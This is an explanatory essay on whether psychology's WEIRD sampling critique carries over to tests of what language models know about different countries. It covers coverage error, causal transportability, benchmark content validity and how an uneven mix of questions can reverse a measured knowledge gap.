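# Does the WEIRD sampling critique apply to tests of what language models know about different countries?

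## The WEIRD critique, and how language models are tested country by country

The WEIRD critique is an argument about sampling in psychology. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) objected that the behavioural sciences drew conclusions about all human beings from experiments on people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Tests of language models have since raised a similar-looking problem. Researchers ask a model the same questions about one country after another, score the answers, and often read the results as evidence that the model knows less about poorer countries. Some of these tests concern AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and resources with which countries manage AI, and two such audits, published by a single author in 2026, produced opposite results. Whether the WEIRD critique applies to these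 tests depends on which part of it one has in mind, since the original argument is about the people who take part in experiments, whereas these tests sample questions about countries.

### What a test by country consists of

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. The program predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Further training turns this predictor into a system that answers questions. When a user asks for Chad's literacy rate, the model generates a likely continuation rather than looking the figure up in a table. Whether the answer is right depends a good deal on how often the figure occurred in the training text. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is therefore shorthand for its reliably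 producing the right answer. Many current systems can also search the web, so testers who want to measure stored knowledge have to switch the search off.

A country-indexed question set is a test with items about many countries, where an item is a question paired with its correct answer. Its builders usually produce the questions from a template, such as "What share of adults in [country] could read in [year]?" They take the reference answers from a database of indicators, which are statistics that an organisation records for many countries, such as literacy or the number of AI patents. They also need a scoring rule. If the reference value is 52 percent and the model answers 50, the answer is wrong under a rule of exact match but counts as correct under one that allows a 5 percent error, because 50 is about 4 percent below 52. A governance benchmark is a country-indexed question set about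 laws, institutions, policy or state capacity. Its reference answers may also be dates, names of agencies, or yes or no.

A model can fail a question without giving a wrong answer. It may refuse, saying it has no reliable data, or give an answer that may be true but is too vague to score, such as that the country has taken several steps towards regulating AI. Wrong figures mislead users in a way that refusals don't. How the tester treats refusals can also change which countries score higher. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions about rich countries right and 40 wrong, while on 100 questions about poor countries it gets 45 right and 15 wrong and refuses the other 40. If the tester counts refusals as errors, the model scores 45 percent on poor countries, 15 points below its 60 percent on rich ones. If the tester leaves them out, it scores 75 percent on poor countries, 15 points above.

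Most of these tests aim to measure a geographic knowledge gap, a difference in how accurately a model answers comparable questions about different places. They often compare the Global North with the Global South, a rough division of the world into richer and poorer countries. Matched questions make the comparison fair because the tester asks the same things about every country and marks each answer against the correct answer for that country. If the tester asks a different mix of questions about each group of countries, part of the difference in scores comes from the mix, which is called a composition effect.

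### Who took part in psychology's experiments

Psychologists had worried about their samples long before 2010. In *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023) trace the complaint back to 1946, when one researcher remarked that the science of human behaviour was largely a science of college sophomores. In a leading social psychology journal, the share of studies on college students rose from 20 percent in 1949 to 49 percent in 1959. Across four such journals, it had reached 70 percent by 1979.

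Henrich and colleagues relied on a count by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who went through the top journals in six subfields for the years 2003 to 2007. The United States supplied 68 percent of the participants. North America, Europe, Australia and Israel together supplied 96 percent, although they held only 12 percent of the world's population. Among first authors, 73 percent worked at American universities and 99 percent at Western ones. In the main journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to end up in a study as a random person from outside the West. The blog Replication Index objects that the label "WEIRD" makes the field's samples sound more diverse than they were, because it also covers France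 and Sweden, while the standard participant was a white, middle-class American student.

Survey statisticians have terms for this situation. The target population is everything that a conclusion has to cover, here the whole of humanity. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers actually draw, here something like the sign-up sheet of an American psychology department. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the target and that part differs from the rest. Its size follows from two quantities:

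coverage error = (share of the target outside the frame) × (average inside the frame − average outside it)

If psychologists sampled only the countries with 12 percent of the world's people, and the average result elsewhere were 10 points lower, their estimate for humanity would be 8.8 points too high. If the average elsewhere were the same, the error would be zero, no matter how many people the sample left out. A count of participants shows only what share of people were left out, so to show that psychology had gone wrong, the critics also had to show that those people respond differently.

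### Variation, and who stands at the extreme

Henrich and colleagues claimed that experimental results vary substantially between populations, even for processes that psychologists had assumed to be universal. They also claimed that WEIRD people are frequent outliers, and so among the worst populations to generalise from. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) singled out the claim about outliers as the more controversial.

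The claims require different evidence. Comparing two populations can establish that they differ, but showing which one is unusual requires comparing many populations on one scale. Henrich and colleagues acknowledged this limit in many of the studies they collected. Because broader comparisons are rare, they used them where they could and otherwise relied on groups of smaller studies. Their review compared industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western industrialised societies, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. They left out personality traits and personal values, which psychologists already expect to vary, and took no position on whether the differences they found were cultural, environmental or genetic.

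They also said researchers may generalise tentatively from a narrow sample if they have good evidence that a trait varies little across populations, or if the sample comes from near the centre of the human distribution, because the result will then at least be close to typical. The critique needed both of its claims because the claim that populations vary removes the first justification and the claim that WEIRD people are outliers removes the second.

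Their best evidence comes from economic games, described most fully in a draft of the paper, *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009). In the ultimatum game, two strangers play once, for real money. The proposer offers part of a sum to the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Students in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer between 40 and 50 percent, most often exactly half, and they often reject offers below about 30 percent. If both players were purely selfish, the responder would accept any positive offer, and the proposer, foreseeing this, would offer next to nothing. By the mid-1990s researchers were treating the students' behavior as evidence of motives that had evolved in the whole species.

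Researchers in two linked projects then ran the ultimatum game and related games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers in Africa, Amazonia, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. The draft compares 15 societies for the second project, including a sample of non-student American adults. The Americans made the second-highest average offers in the ultimatum game, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

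Another measure, which reflects willingness to punish, is the offer that would earn a proposer the most money, given how often people in that society reject offers of each size. For example, if responders reject an offer of 10 percent half the time and always accept 30 percent, the proposer gets 45 percent on average from the low offer and 70 percent from the higher one, so the higher offer earns more. On this measure the Americans tied with the Sursurunga, at a level five times that of 70 percent of the other societies.

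These results support the claim about variation very well. They support the claim about outliers in a more limited form, since a village society in the Pacific is at the same end of the scale as the United States, and Henrich and colleagues conceded that people from industrialised societies are not unique. They also remarked that the Tsimane, at the opposite end, are about as representative of the species as Americans are. Three scholars had built an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game and found that it matched students' behaviour only when they added a role for reputation. In a thought experiment, Henrich and colleagues argued that if the available data had come from Tsimane villages, where people make low offers and do not reject them, the simpler model would have fitted and nobody would have looked for a missing factor.

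Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and in societies whose people belonged to a world religion, and these two factors together accounted for much of the variation. So the games may measure norms for dealing with money and strangers that only some societies have developed.

The same draft also lists findings that held up across very different societies, including the ability to tell colours apart, a rough sense of quantity, and the recognition of basic facial expressions. For facial expressions, the shared component explained 58 percent of the variance in recognition and the culturally specific component explained 9 percent. Henrich and colleagues expected people to have many traits in common, but objected that researchers cannot tell which traits those are from a database of American students.

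### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which shows two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, as on an arrow, and on the other they spread away from it. Most readers of psychology textbooks see the line with the spreading fins as longer. In the 1960s a team led by Marshall Segall showed versions of the figure with different line lengths to nearly 2,000 people in 16 samples around the world. The team measured how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be before people judged the two equal.

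American undergraduates needed a difference of about a fifth, the largest in the study. For the San foragers of the Kalahari, the figure was indistinguishable from zero. Henrich and colleagues adopted Segall's explanation that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to read such fins as signs of depth. On this view, the illusion comes from a particular kind of built environment, and most people in history would not have seen it. They asked which psychological processes anyone can assume to be universal if even the perceived length of a line depends on where a person grew up.

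Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, conclude that this account is almost certainly false. They gather five lines of evidence against it:

- Many animals are subject to the illusion. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that looks longer to people, and pigeons, parakeets, horses and lizards give similar results.
- The statistics of natural scenes, without any buildings, are enough to reproduce the effect in models of vision.
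- The figure works without straight lines. Semicircles, groups of dots and even pairs of faces produce it.
- People experience it by touch. In one experiment with raised lines, the shorter-seeming line had to be 30 percent longer to feel equal, against 28 percent by sight.
- It does not require a history of seeing. Nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16 and blind from birth with cataracts, took the test within hours of their first clear sight, and every one of them showed the illusion on every version.

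Henrich and other colleagues had already responded to the last study in 2022. They called the sample tiny and the measure crude, and said nobody had established how much the children had been able to see earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that a result of nine out of nine would occur by chance once in 512 times, that eye examinations were consistent with blindness from birth, and that some participants in the touch experiments had never perceived even light and dark.

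This evidence bears on where the illusion comes from, but it does not settle whether the illusion is equally strong everywhere, since a bias that all people share could still be weaker in some places. Answering that question requires the old field data, which are poor. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, and not among the English. A later study in South Africa found rural Xhosa more susceptible than urban Xhosa.

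In Segall's own data, two of the three least susceptible groups were mine labourers near Johannesburg and the Bété farmers of the Ivory Coast, whose houses had rectangular walls, doors and windows. Only the Zulu and San samples lived mainly in round shelters, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average. The fieldworkers depended on interpreters and could not always be sure what the interpreters had told people. One fieldworker admitted wanting to correct respondents who gave an unexpected answer. Segall's team also excluded many participants as confused or biased, including more than half of some samples. Some were excluded because they chose the illusory answer every time, which lowers their group's measured susceptibility. When everyone was included, the Zulu results were closer to those of the Western samples.

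After this, the 1960s figures no longer support the argument that Henrich and colleagues based on them. Whether culture affects how people see is still an open question. Recent fieldwork compared British and American city dwellers with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. It found profound differences on other illusions, and the researchers drew the opposite conclusion about the role of culture. Part of the trouble is that saying culture "shapes" perception can mean that it creates an effect or only that it strengthens one. *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?* (Amir and Pitt, 2026) treats illusions as one of three disputes that such distinctions could help to clear up.

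None of this justifies testing only students. Amir and Firestone find the general case against narrow samples largely compelling. They dispute its most famous example and, indirectly, the assumption that a difference between two sets of field results must reflect a difference between two peoples.

### Objections to the critique

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 28 commentaries with the 2010 paper. The paper's three authors counted 23 that largely supported their thesis and only one that disagreed decisively, though they acknowledged that their strongest opponents might have chosen not to write.

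Bennis and Medin, in *Weirdness is In the Eye of the Beholder* (2010), accepted that psychology relied too heavily on WEIRD participants but doubted that these participants were especially unusual. They thought WEIRD people appeared unusual because psychologists had developed their tasks and concepts on them. For example, a researcher who refines an experiment until it gives a strong, clean effect among American students has picked a task on which American students score high. Other populations will then tend to score lower, putting the students at the end of the range. Had psychologists developed their tasks in Tsimane villages, the Tsimane might have looked like the outliers. If this objection is right, populations still vary, but a group's position on a scale depends partly on who designed the scale.

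Shweder (2010) raised a deeper doubt, citing the psychologist Donald Campbell's warning that many supposed cultural differences are failures of communication that researchers have reported as differences. In the ultimatum game, people receive money for nothing and divide it with someone they know nothing about, which hardly ever happens outside an experiment. Players in two places may each connect this odd event with a different familiar situation. If so, the researcher has in effect run two experiments. The troubles with Segall's interpreters are a simpler example of this problem. Shweder considers the doubt a good starting point for cultural psychology rather than a reason to give it up, since finding out what people took the question to mean is already a way of studying them.

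In response, the three authors agreed that researchers' own intuitions shape theories and instruments, and they wanted more people from other societies in research teams and among peer reviewers. They rejected the extreme view that researchers should avoid studying their own culture. They also granted that a narrow sample is sometimes adequate, since studying any group of people can show that a phenomenon occurs in humans at all.

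Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that the original critique is too narrow, because participants are only one of at least four overlapping problems. Psychological theory commonly assumes that explanations lie inside the individual and that findings should hold for everyone, and both assumptions have a Western history. The usual method resembles a school examination, in which participants solve artificial problems set by the researcher, whereas an anthropologist might watch people deal with problems of their own choosing. The institutions that fund, house and publish the research are also Western. A laboratory could therefore recruit participants from every continent and still give them all a test modelled on American schooling. The sampling argument still stands, but better sampling alone cannot fix the other problems.

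Another complaint is that "WEIRD" divides the world crudely in two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the term reports that its inventors had warned against this use. Calling everyone else "non-WEIRD" would be like grouping cobras, robins and octopuses as "non-penguins", though they have little else in common. The inventors also asked readers not to place populations on a single scale from WEIRD to its opposite, and not to mistake the acronym for a theory. Researchers have nonetheless debated which countries qualify, and some have calculated indices of WEIRDness letter by letter. A later tool uses global surveys to estimate the cultural distance between particular populations, so it doesn't need a category for everyone else. The warning against dividing the world in two applies to any comparison of two large groups of countries, because a group's average may describe few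 of its members.

Research practice has changed less than the amount of discussion suggests. According to the same Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, over 90 percent of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, and about 87 percent of the world's population supplies only 5 to 8 percent of participants. In *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?*, Henrich told the magazine *Undark* that the paper had so far had little effect on psychology as a discipline.

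Cost is one reason researchers rely on WEIRD samples. *Is Evolutionary Psychology WEIRD or NORMAL?* reports that, in a count of papers from 2012, about 96 percent of those in the leading social psychology journal used only WEIRD samples, compared with 65 percent in a journal of evolutionary psychology. It defends convenience samples within limits. Each observation among the Hadza takes far more time and money than one on a campus, research budgets are finite, and taking a brain scanner to Lake Eyasi is impractical. This defence is reasonable, but researchers still need a way to decide which studies require the more expensive samples.

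Testing more countries does not automatically show whether culture matters, because we learn little from finding no difference between places that nobody had reason to expect to differ. A large replication project, Many Labs 2, repeated well-known experiments at sites in many countries and found little evidence that culture affected the results. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* objects that the project chose neither its experiments nor its sites based on a theory about where results should differ. One experiment tested what people associate with living in the north or south of a city. The original researchers had compared the United States with Hong Kong, but the replication added other countries without considering why north and south should have any particular meaning there.

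### When a narrow sample misleads

In 2022, Dominik Deffner, Julia Rohrer and Richard McElreath proposed a general causal framework for deciding when findings carry over from one population to another. On their account, a narrow sample misleads only when it differs from the target population on something that affects the result, no matter how many other differences there are.

*Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* draws guidelines from the framework. Researchers first name the exact quantity they want for each target population, such as the probability that a child between 5 and 10 solves a certain task. Then they state what they can estimate from the children they tested, and connect the two with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To draw the diagram, they have to write down their assumptions before they analyse the data.

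A selection node added to the diagram shows where populations differ. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains the convention for medical studies. An arrow from the node to a variable means that the variable differs between populations. An arrow from a variable to the node means that the variable influenced who got into the data, so the datasets differ even if the populations do not. For the ultimatum game, one would draw an arrow from the node to involvement in markets and another from involvement in markets to the size of offers. The difference between populations then affects the result, so a finding from students does not carry over unchanged. If the populations also differ in average height, and height has no effect on offers, the height difference does not affect whether the finding carries over, however large it is.

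The reasoning takes only a little arithmetic. Call the relevant characteristic z. The average result in any population is then

average = sum over all z of (share of people with z) × (average result among people with z)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people offer 45 percent on average in communities with much market trade and 27 percent in communities with little, and that each group makes up half of the target population. The true average is then 36 percent. A sample drawn 80 percent from the trading communities gives 41.4 percent, which is too high, but the researcher can correct it by weighting the two groups equally, a method statisticians call poststratification. A sample drawn entirely from the trading communities gives 45 percent, and weighting cannot correct it because the sample includes no one from the other group. Poststratification also assumes that people in the sample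 behave like people from the same kind of community in the target population. If the villagers who agreed to play were more generous than their neighbours, the weighted average would still be too high.

This last condition is called conditional independence, which means that once the analyst accounts for z, whether a person entered the sample is unrelated to that person's result. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* identifies it as the key requirement for valid estimates from non-random samples, rather than the common demand that a sample resemble its target on every measured variable. A sample can therefore give valid estimates even if it looks very unlike humanity, and a sample that matches humanity on age, sex and income can still fail if nobody recorded the characteristic that mattered.

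This test gives different results for the two cases from 2010. If Amir and Firestone are right that the Müller-Lyer illusion does not depend on upbringing, then American students were suitable participants for showing that it exists, even though they were a narrow sample. They were unsuitable for studying offers in the ultimatum game, because market trade appears to affect the offers and the students all came from a society with a high level of it.

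Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, adds that restricting a sample is sometimes correct. For example, a study of care for the elderly should not recruit young children. He reuses the acronym in lower case, with "weird" standing for wrongly estimated inferences owing to inappropriate restriction and distortion. Distortion means measurement error, which covers Shweder's worry about communication, since a question that people in two places understand differently doesn't measure what it is meant to in at least one of them. Psychologists often use statistical tests to check whether a questionnaire works the same way across groups, but Bulbulia argues that such tests cannot remove these biases, which lie in the causal structure that produced the data.

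*A causal inference framework for poststratification* acknowledges that researchers cannot verify the framework's central assumption, conditional independence, from their own dataset, and that unobserved factors always influence both who enters a sample and the outcome to some degree. Researchers have to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the data came about, or by measuring some of the people the sample missed.

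## Which parts of the critique carry over from people to questions

Psychologists test students to learn about people in general. A test of a language model has no sample of participants, because the model itself is being studied. But testers do select questions, and they usually draw conclusions about more than the questions they selected. The WEIRD critique's objection to narrow samples therefore applies to the questions.

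### What a country test samples

A tester who writes the question "What share of adults in Chad could read in 2015?" has to choose a country, a topic, a year, a language and a wording. A test can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in the others. Suppose it covers ten topics in 190 countries, for one year, in English, with one wording per topic. Its 1,900 items leave out hardly any country but cover only ten topics. If the model is unusually accurate on literacy rates, scores will rise for many countries at once, and adding more countries will not average out the effect.

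Educational testers worked on this problem long before language models existed, because a school exam also uses a few dozen questions to stand for a much larger body of knowledge. According to Linn's *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980), the validity of a test's content depends on how clearly the tester has defined the domain and how well the items represent it.

Most builders of AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, pay little attention to how they sample test items. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Bean and colleagues treat the items in each benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that was readily available, and in another 27 percent some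 did. Only 17.1 percent included any items drawn at random from a defined set. Benchmark builders thus use existing datasets much as psychologists used students who signed up on campus, because they are easy to get. One example in the paper is a benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics examination held without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

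The survey terms carry over too. For a governance benchmark, the target population might be all the facts about how countries govern AI. The sampling frame is the list of facts for which the tester has answers, often the filled cells of a database. Coverage error arises separately for each group of countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database contains 80 percent of the target facts about rich countries and 20 percent of those about poor ones. For rich countries, the model knows 60 percent of the facts in the database and 50 percent of those missing from it. For poor countries, it knows 50 percent of the facts in the database and 20 percent of those missing. Over all the target facts, the model would score 58 percent on rich countries and 26 percent on poor ones, a gap of 32 points. On a test built from the database, it would score 60 and 50 percent, a gap of only 10 points.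 With some other numbers, the test would exaggerate the gap.

Asking more questions from the same frame does not correct the frame's bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which users had graded every reply, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew. The 95 percent confidence intervals should have contained the true value 95 times in 100, but they did so much less often, because a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the same wrong number.

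Coverage is only one source of error. The usual framework in survey research, summarised in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), also includes sampling and nonresponse as problems of representation, and validity, measurement error and processing as problems of measurement. A model's refusals correspond to nonresponse, and a scoring program's misreading of an answer is a processing error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied this approach to 141 items from an AI safety test. The panel of three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in scores, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. That result may not hold for factual questions with numerical answers, which need less judgement to mark. Such an analysis can show how much scores depend on judges and wordings, but it cannot reveal topics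 missing from the test.

When the conclusion is about language models in general, the models tested are also a sample. A gap in one model may be absent from the same company's next model, so a general conclusion requires testing several models.

Henrich and colleagues also claimed that populations vary and that WEIRD people are outliers. Applied to questions, these claims would be that the gap between what models know about rich and poor countries differs from topic to topic, and that the facts in databases are unusual. The second claim is plausible because organisations publish the indicators they compile and others copy them, so these figures may occur in training text more often than uncompiled facts about the same country. Testers would have to ask about facts from outside the databases to show this.

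### WEIRD text and WEIRD values

AI researchers more often use "WEIRD" to describe the text a model learns from, or the people whose attitudes its answers resemble. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), including Joseph Henrich, use it for both in *Which Humans?*. They collected 1,000 answers from OpenAI's model GPT to each of a set of questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble its people's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a measure of cultural distance.

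Atari and colleagues think training text is the most likely reason. People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to write things that AI companies can easily collect. About 3.6 billion people had no internet access at the time. The team inferred the explanation from these facts, since they studied the model's answers and not its training text.

One of the survey's questions, whether most people can be trusted, has no correct answer. A model that answers it as a Dutch person would has made no mistake, though one may object that its answer represents the Dutch and not Ethiopians. Resembling WEIRD countries is also not always a defect. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave survey questions to five models and found that GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD countries, while the answers from BLOOM, a model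 built for many languages, were the least close. The less WEIRD models gave more culturally varied answers, but they were 2 to 4 percent more likely to produce answers that violated human rights, for example by agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. A test of literacy rates involves no such trade-off, because a correct figure for Chad is better than a wrong one.

Some studies fall between these two cases. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how people in 59 countries had answered the World Values Survey. The survey supplies the correct answers, and the models' predictions were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. This is close to a gap in geographic knowledge, where the facts are about people's opinions.

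In such studies, "representative" means that a model's answers match those of a population, but a match on average can hide errors in how groups within that population differ. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models reproduced each social group's answers and, separately, whether the same groups resembled each other in the model's answers as in the survey. Across 164 combinations of model variant, question and method, the median was about 0.83 for accuracy and about 0.06 for the pattern of resemblance, each out of a maximum of 1. The models often came close to each group's answers while getting the differences between groups wrong.

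The questions in a governance benchmark have to represent a body of facts, which is a different requirement from having a representative sample of people. Studies of values also need representative questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares models with the World Values Survey, and one of its checks is whether the chosen survey items adequately represent the broader range of human values. A study could compare a model with people from every country and still ask about too narrow a range of values.

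Skewed training text may cause a knowledge gap, but it does not make the test that finds the gap a bad one. If a model is trained on little text about Chad, a well-sampled test should find low accuracy on questions about Chad.

### Four claims and the samples they need

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 percent of a test's items about richer countries and 45 percent of those about poorer ones. A tester might draw four conclusions, each requiring stronger assumptions about the items than the one before.

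| Claim | What it has to cover | What it requires of the items |
|---|---|---|
| The model did worse on these items about poorer countries | The items in the test | Correct answers and consistent marking |
| The model knows less about how poorer countries govern AI | All governance facts, under a stated definition | A spread across the whole domain, or evidence that the gap is similar in the parts left out |
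| The model knows less about poorer countries in general | Facts of every kind | A spread across many domains, or similar gaps in many separate tests |
| The gap has a particular cause, such as sparse training text | The gap as it is and as it would be without that cause | The same spread, if the claim is general, and comparisons in which the suspected cause varies and its rivals do not |

The claim about these items needs no representative sample because the test already contains everything the claim covers. The coverage error is therefore zero, however the tester chose the questions. Linn similarly treats a report that a pupil answered 75 percent of the questions correctly as a plain summary, but a statement that the pupil can answer 75 percent of the questions in the domain as an inference that needs evidence. Even the plain summary can be wrong if the reference answers are wrong, and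 if the model answers differently each time, the tester has to repeat the questions. Such a result can still be useful, because one wrong date for a country's data protection law proves that the model makes such errors. Henrich and colleagues likewise granted that any group of people can show that a phenomenon occurs in humans.

*Position* (2025), a paper that treats evaluating generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, distinguishes two failures of content validity. The definition may leave out important aspects of the concept, or the questions may not fit the definition. A claim about governance knowledge can fail in either way. A benchmark that defines AI governance as legislation and national strategies leaves out court rulings and the staffing of regulators. One that defines it broadly but asks only about patents and investment has questions that don't fit its definition.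 Problems with definitions are common. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of benchmarks defined what they measured, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions for drawing broader conclusions from a score. To estimate how a model would do on more questions of the same kind, it is enough to have many items that are independent of the model and drawn independently from a single distribution. Independence from the model usually means that the developers did not train it on the test data. A knowledge test needs a looser condition, because a model can hardly know Chad's literacy rate unless the figure was in its training text. Training on the questions themselves, with their answers, would still invalidate the test.

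A broader conclusion, about other benchmarks, also requires performance to hold up across related problems and ways of scoring. A conclusion about the general ability behind a benchmark requires, in addition, that the benchmark capture the essential aspects of that ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate the difficulty using ImageNet, a test in which programs identify the contents of photographs. When other researchers rebuilt the test by the original procedure, programs did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which program is better much more firmly than claims about how often any of them is right.

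The ImageNet programs could be ranked fairly because they all classified the same pictures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark partly as a shared framework for comparing models. A test comparing what a model knows about two groups of countries has a similar shared basis only if the tester asks matched questions about both. Otherwise, the test can be wrong about which group the model knows better, as well as about the size of the gap.

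Identifying causes requires a different kind of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes internal validity (whether one thing caused another) from external validity (where a finding generalises), and warns that neither guarantees the other. A perfect random sample of governance facts could show that a gap exists without showing why. Poorer countries may have less text about them, less of it in English, or official figures that change more often after publication, and these tend to occur together. Conversely, if a developer trained two copies of a model that differed only in how much text about Chad they received, even a short, unrepresentative test could show that the extra text improved the answers to those questions. Concluding that sparse text explains the gap in general would require both the controlled comparison and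 a wide range of questions.

### How the mix of questions can reverse a gap

When the two regions get different mixes of questions, an observed gap has two components. Let k be a kind of question, such as easy or hard. For each region, let a be the model's accuracy on questions of that kind and f the share of the region's questions that belong to it. The region's overall score is the sum over k of f × a. The gap between the Global North and the Global South is then

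North − South = sum over k of (mean f) × (a North − a South) + sum over k of (mean a) × (f North − f South)

where each mean is the average of the northern and southern values. If one multiplies out the right-hand side, every term that combines one region's f with the other region's a cancels, leaving the difference between the two overall scores. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from accuracy on the same kinds of question. The second is the composition effect. Demographers do the same calculation when they compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

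An invented example shows how large the composition effect can be:

| Region | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Share easy | Share hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 4% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| South | 35% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 33.25% |

The model is more accurate on the North for both kinds of question, by 5 points on easy ones and 4 on hard ones, but its overall score is 11.25 points lower there because the North has a larger share of hard questions. On average across the regions, 72.5 percent of questions are easy and 27.5 percent are hard, so the differences in accuracy contribute 0.725 × 5 + 0.275 × 4, or about +4.7 points, to the gap. The North's share of easy questions is 45 points lower, and its share of hard ones is 45 points higher. Average accuracy is 37.5 percent on easy questions and 2 percent on hard ones, so this difference in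 mix contributes −0.45 × 37.5 + 0.45 × 2, or about −16.0 points. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and something like it probably explains why the two 2026 audits of AI governance disagree.

A tester who sees only the overall scores would conclude that the model knows the South better. With matched questions, the second sum is zero because every f is the same in both regions. The North would then lead by 4.5 points if half the questions were easy in both regions, and by 4.95 points if 95 percent were. The 4.7 in the decomposition is the average of these two figures, rounded to one decimal place. Here the North leads whatever the mix, because it leads on both kinds of question. If it led on one kind and trailed on the other, which region scored higher could depend on the mix.

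The calculation depends on how the analyst sorts questions into kinds. If the "easy" questions about one region are harder than the "easy" questions about another, the gap in difficulty would look like a gap in knowledge. If the test has no hard questions about the South at all, the model's accuracy on them is missing and no formula can supply it. Poststratification fails for the same reason when a sample includes nobody from one group.

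Whether a composition effect is a problem depends on what the scores are used for. Someone who wants to know how often the model is right about the facts in a particular database should use the overall scores, without correcting for the uneven mix. But it is a mistake to use those scores to judge which countries the model knows better.

### Objections to the comparison with people

Questions are much easier to obtain than people, and a tester can write a thousand of them about Tanzania in an afternoon. The expense of recruiting people partly excuses narrow samples in psychology, but testers have no such excuse for a narrow list of topics. Testers also have complete control over which items they use from a list, so Kawano and colleagues recommend that they draw a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection greater than zero.

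Even so, people who can write any question won't necessarily write representative ones. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, points out that writing questions is unlike drawing people at random from a population. He conjectures that writers usually produce their best questions first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into separate subgroups. One remedy is a rule that generates every possible question, so that a computer can draw from them at random. Linn found few complete rules of this kind, mostly for narrow skills such as arithmetic, and an ambitious scheme for turning passages of text into questions had produced some that were meaningless or trivial. Linn also describes a check proposed by Lee Cronbach, a theorist of educational testing. Two teams independently write a test from the same specification, and the more their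 tests differ, the less the specification determines what the test contains. Builders of governance benchmarks could do this to see how much a measured gap depends on who wrote the questions.

The tester also needs a correct answer to score each question. To mark a model's reply about how many people work for Chad's data protection authority, for example, the tester first has to find the number. In practice, the sample is therefore limited to questions with recorded answers, and records may well be thinnest for the countries the tester most wants to know about.

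Another objection is that countries, unlike people, are few enough to list in full. McDonald mentions a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies, where the writer soon runs out of items. A test that asks for the capital of every country similarly covers its whole domain, so the most literal version of the WEIRD complaint, that researchers looked at a handful of rich countries and ignored the rest, does not apply to it. But including every country does not solve the problem for other things a test samples, such as topics. A test of ten topics in every country still covers only a tiny part of what there is to know about those countries.

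A full list can also have gaps and mistakes. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) warns that a national census has coverage and measurement errors, and that researchers who use one as the standard of truth treat those errors as negligible. Country tests make much the same assumption when they score a model against official statistics. If the official figure is wrong and the model gives a better one, the test marks the model's answer wrong.

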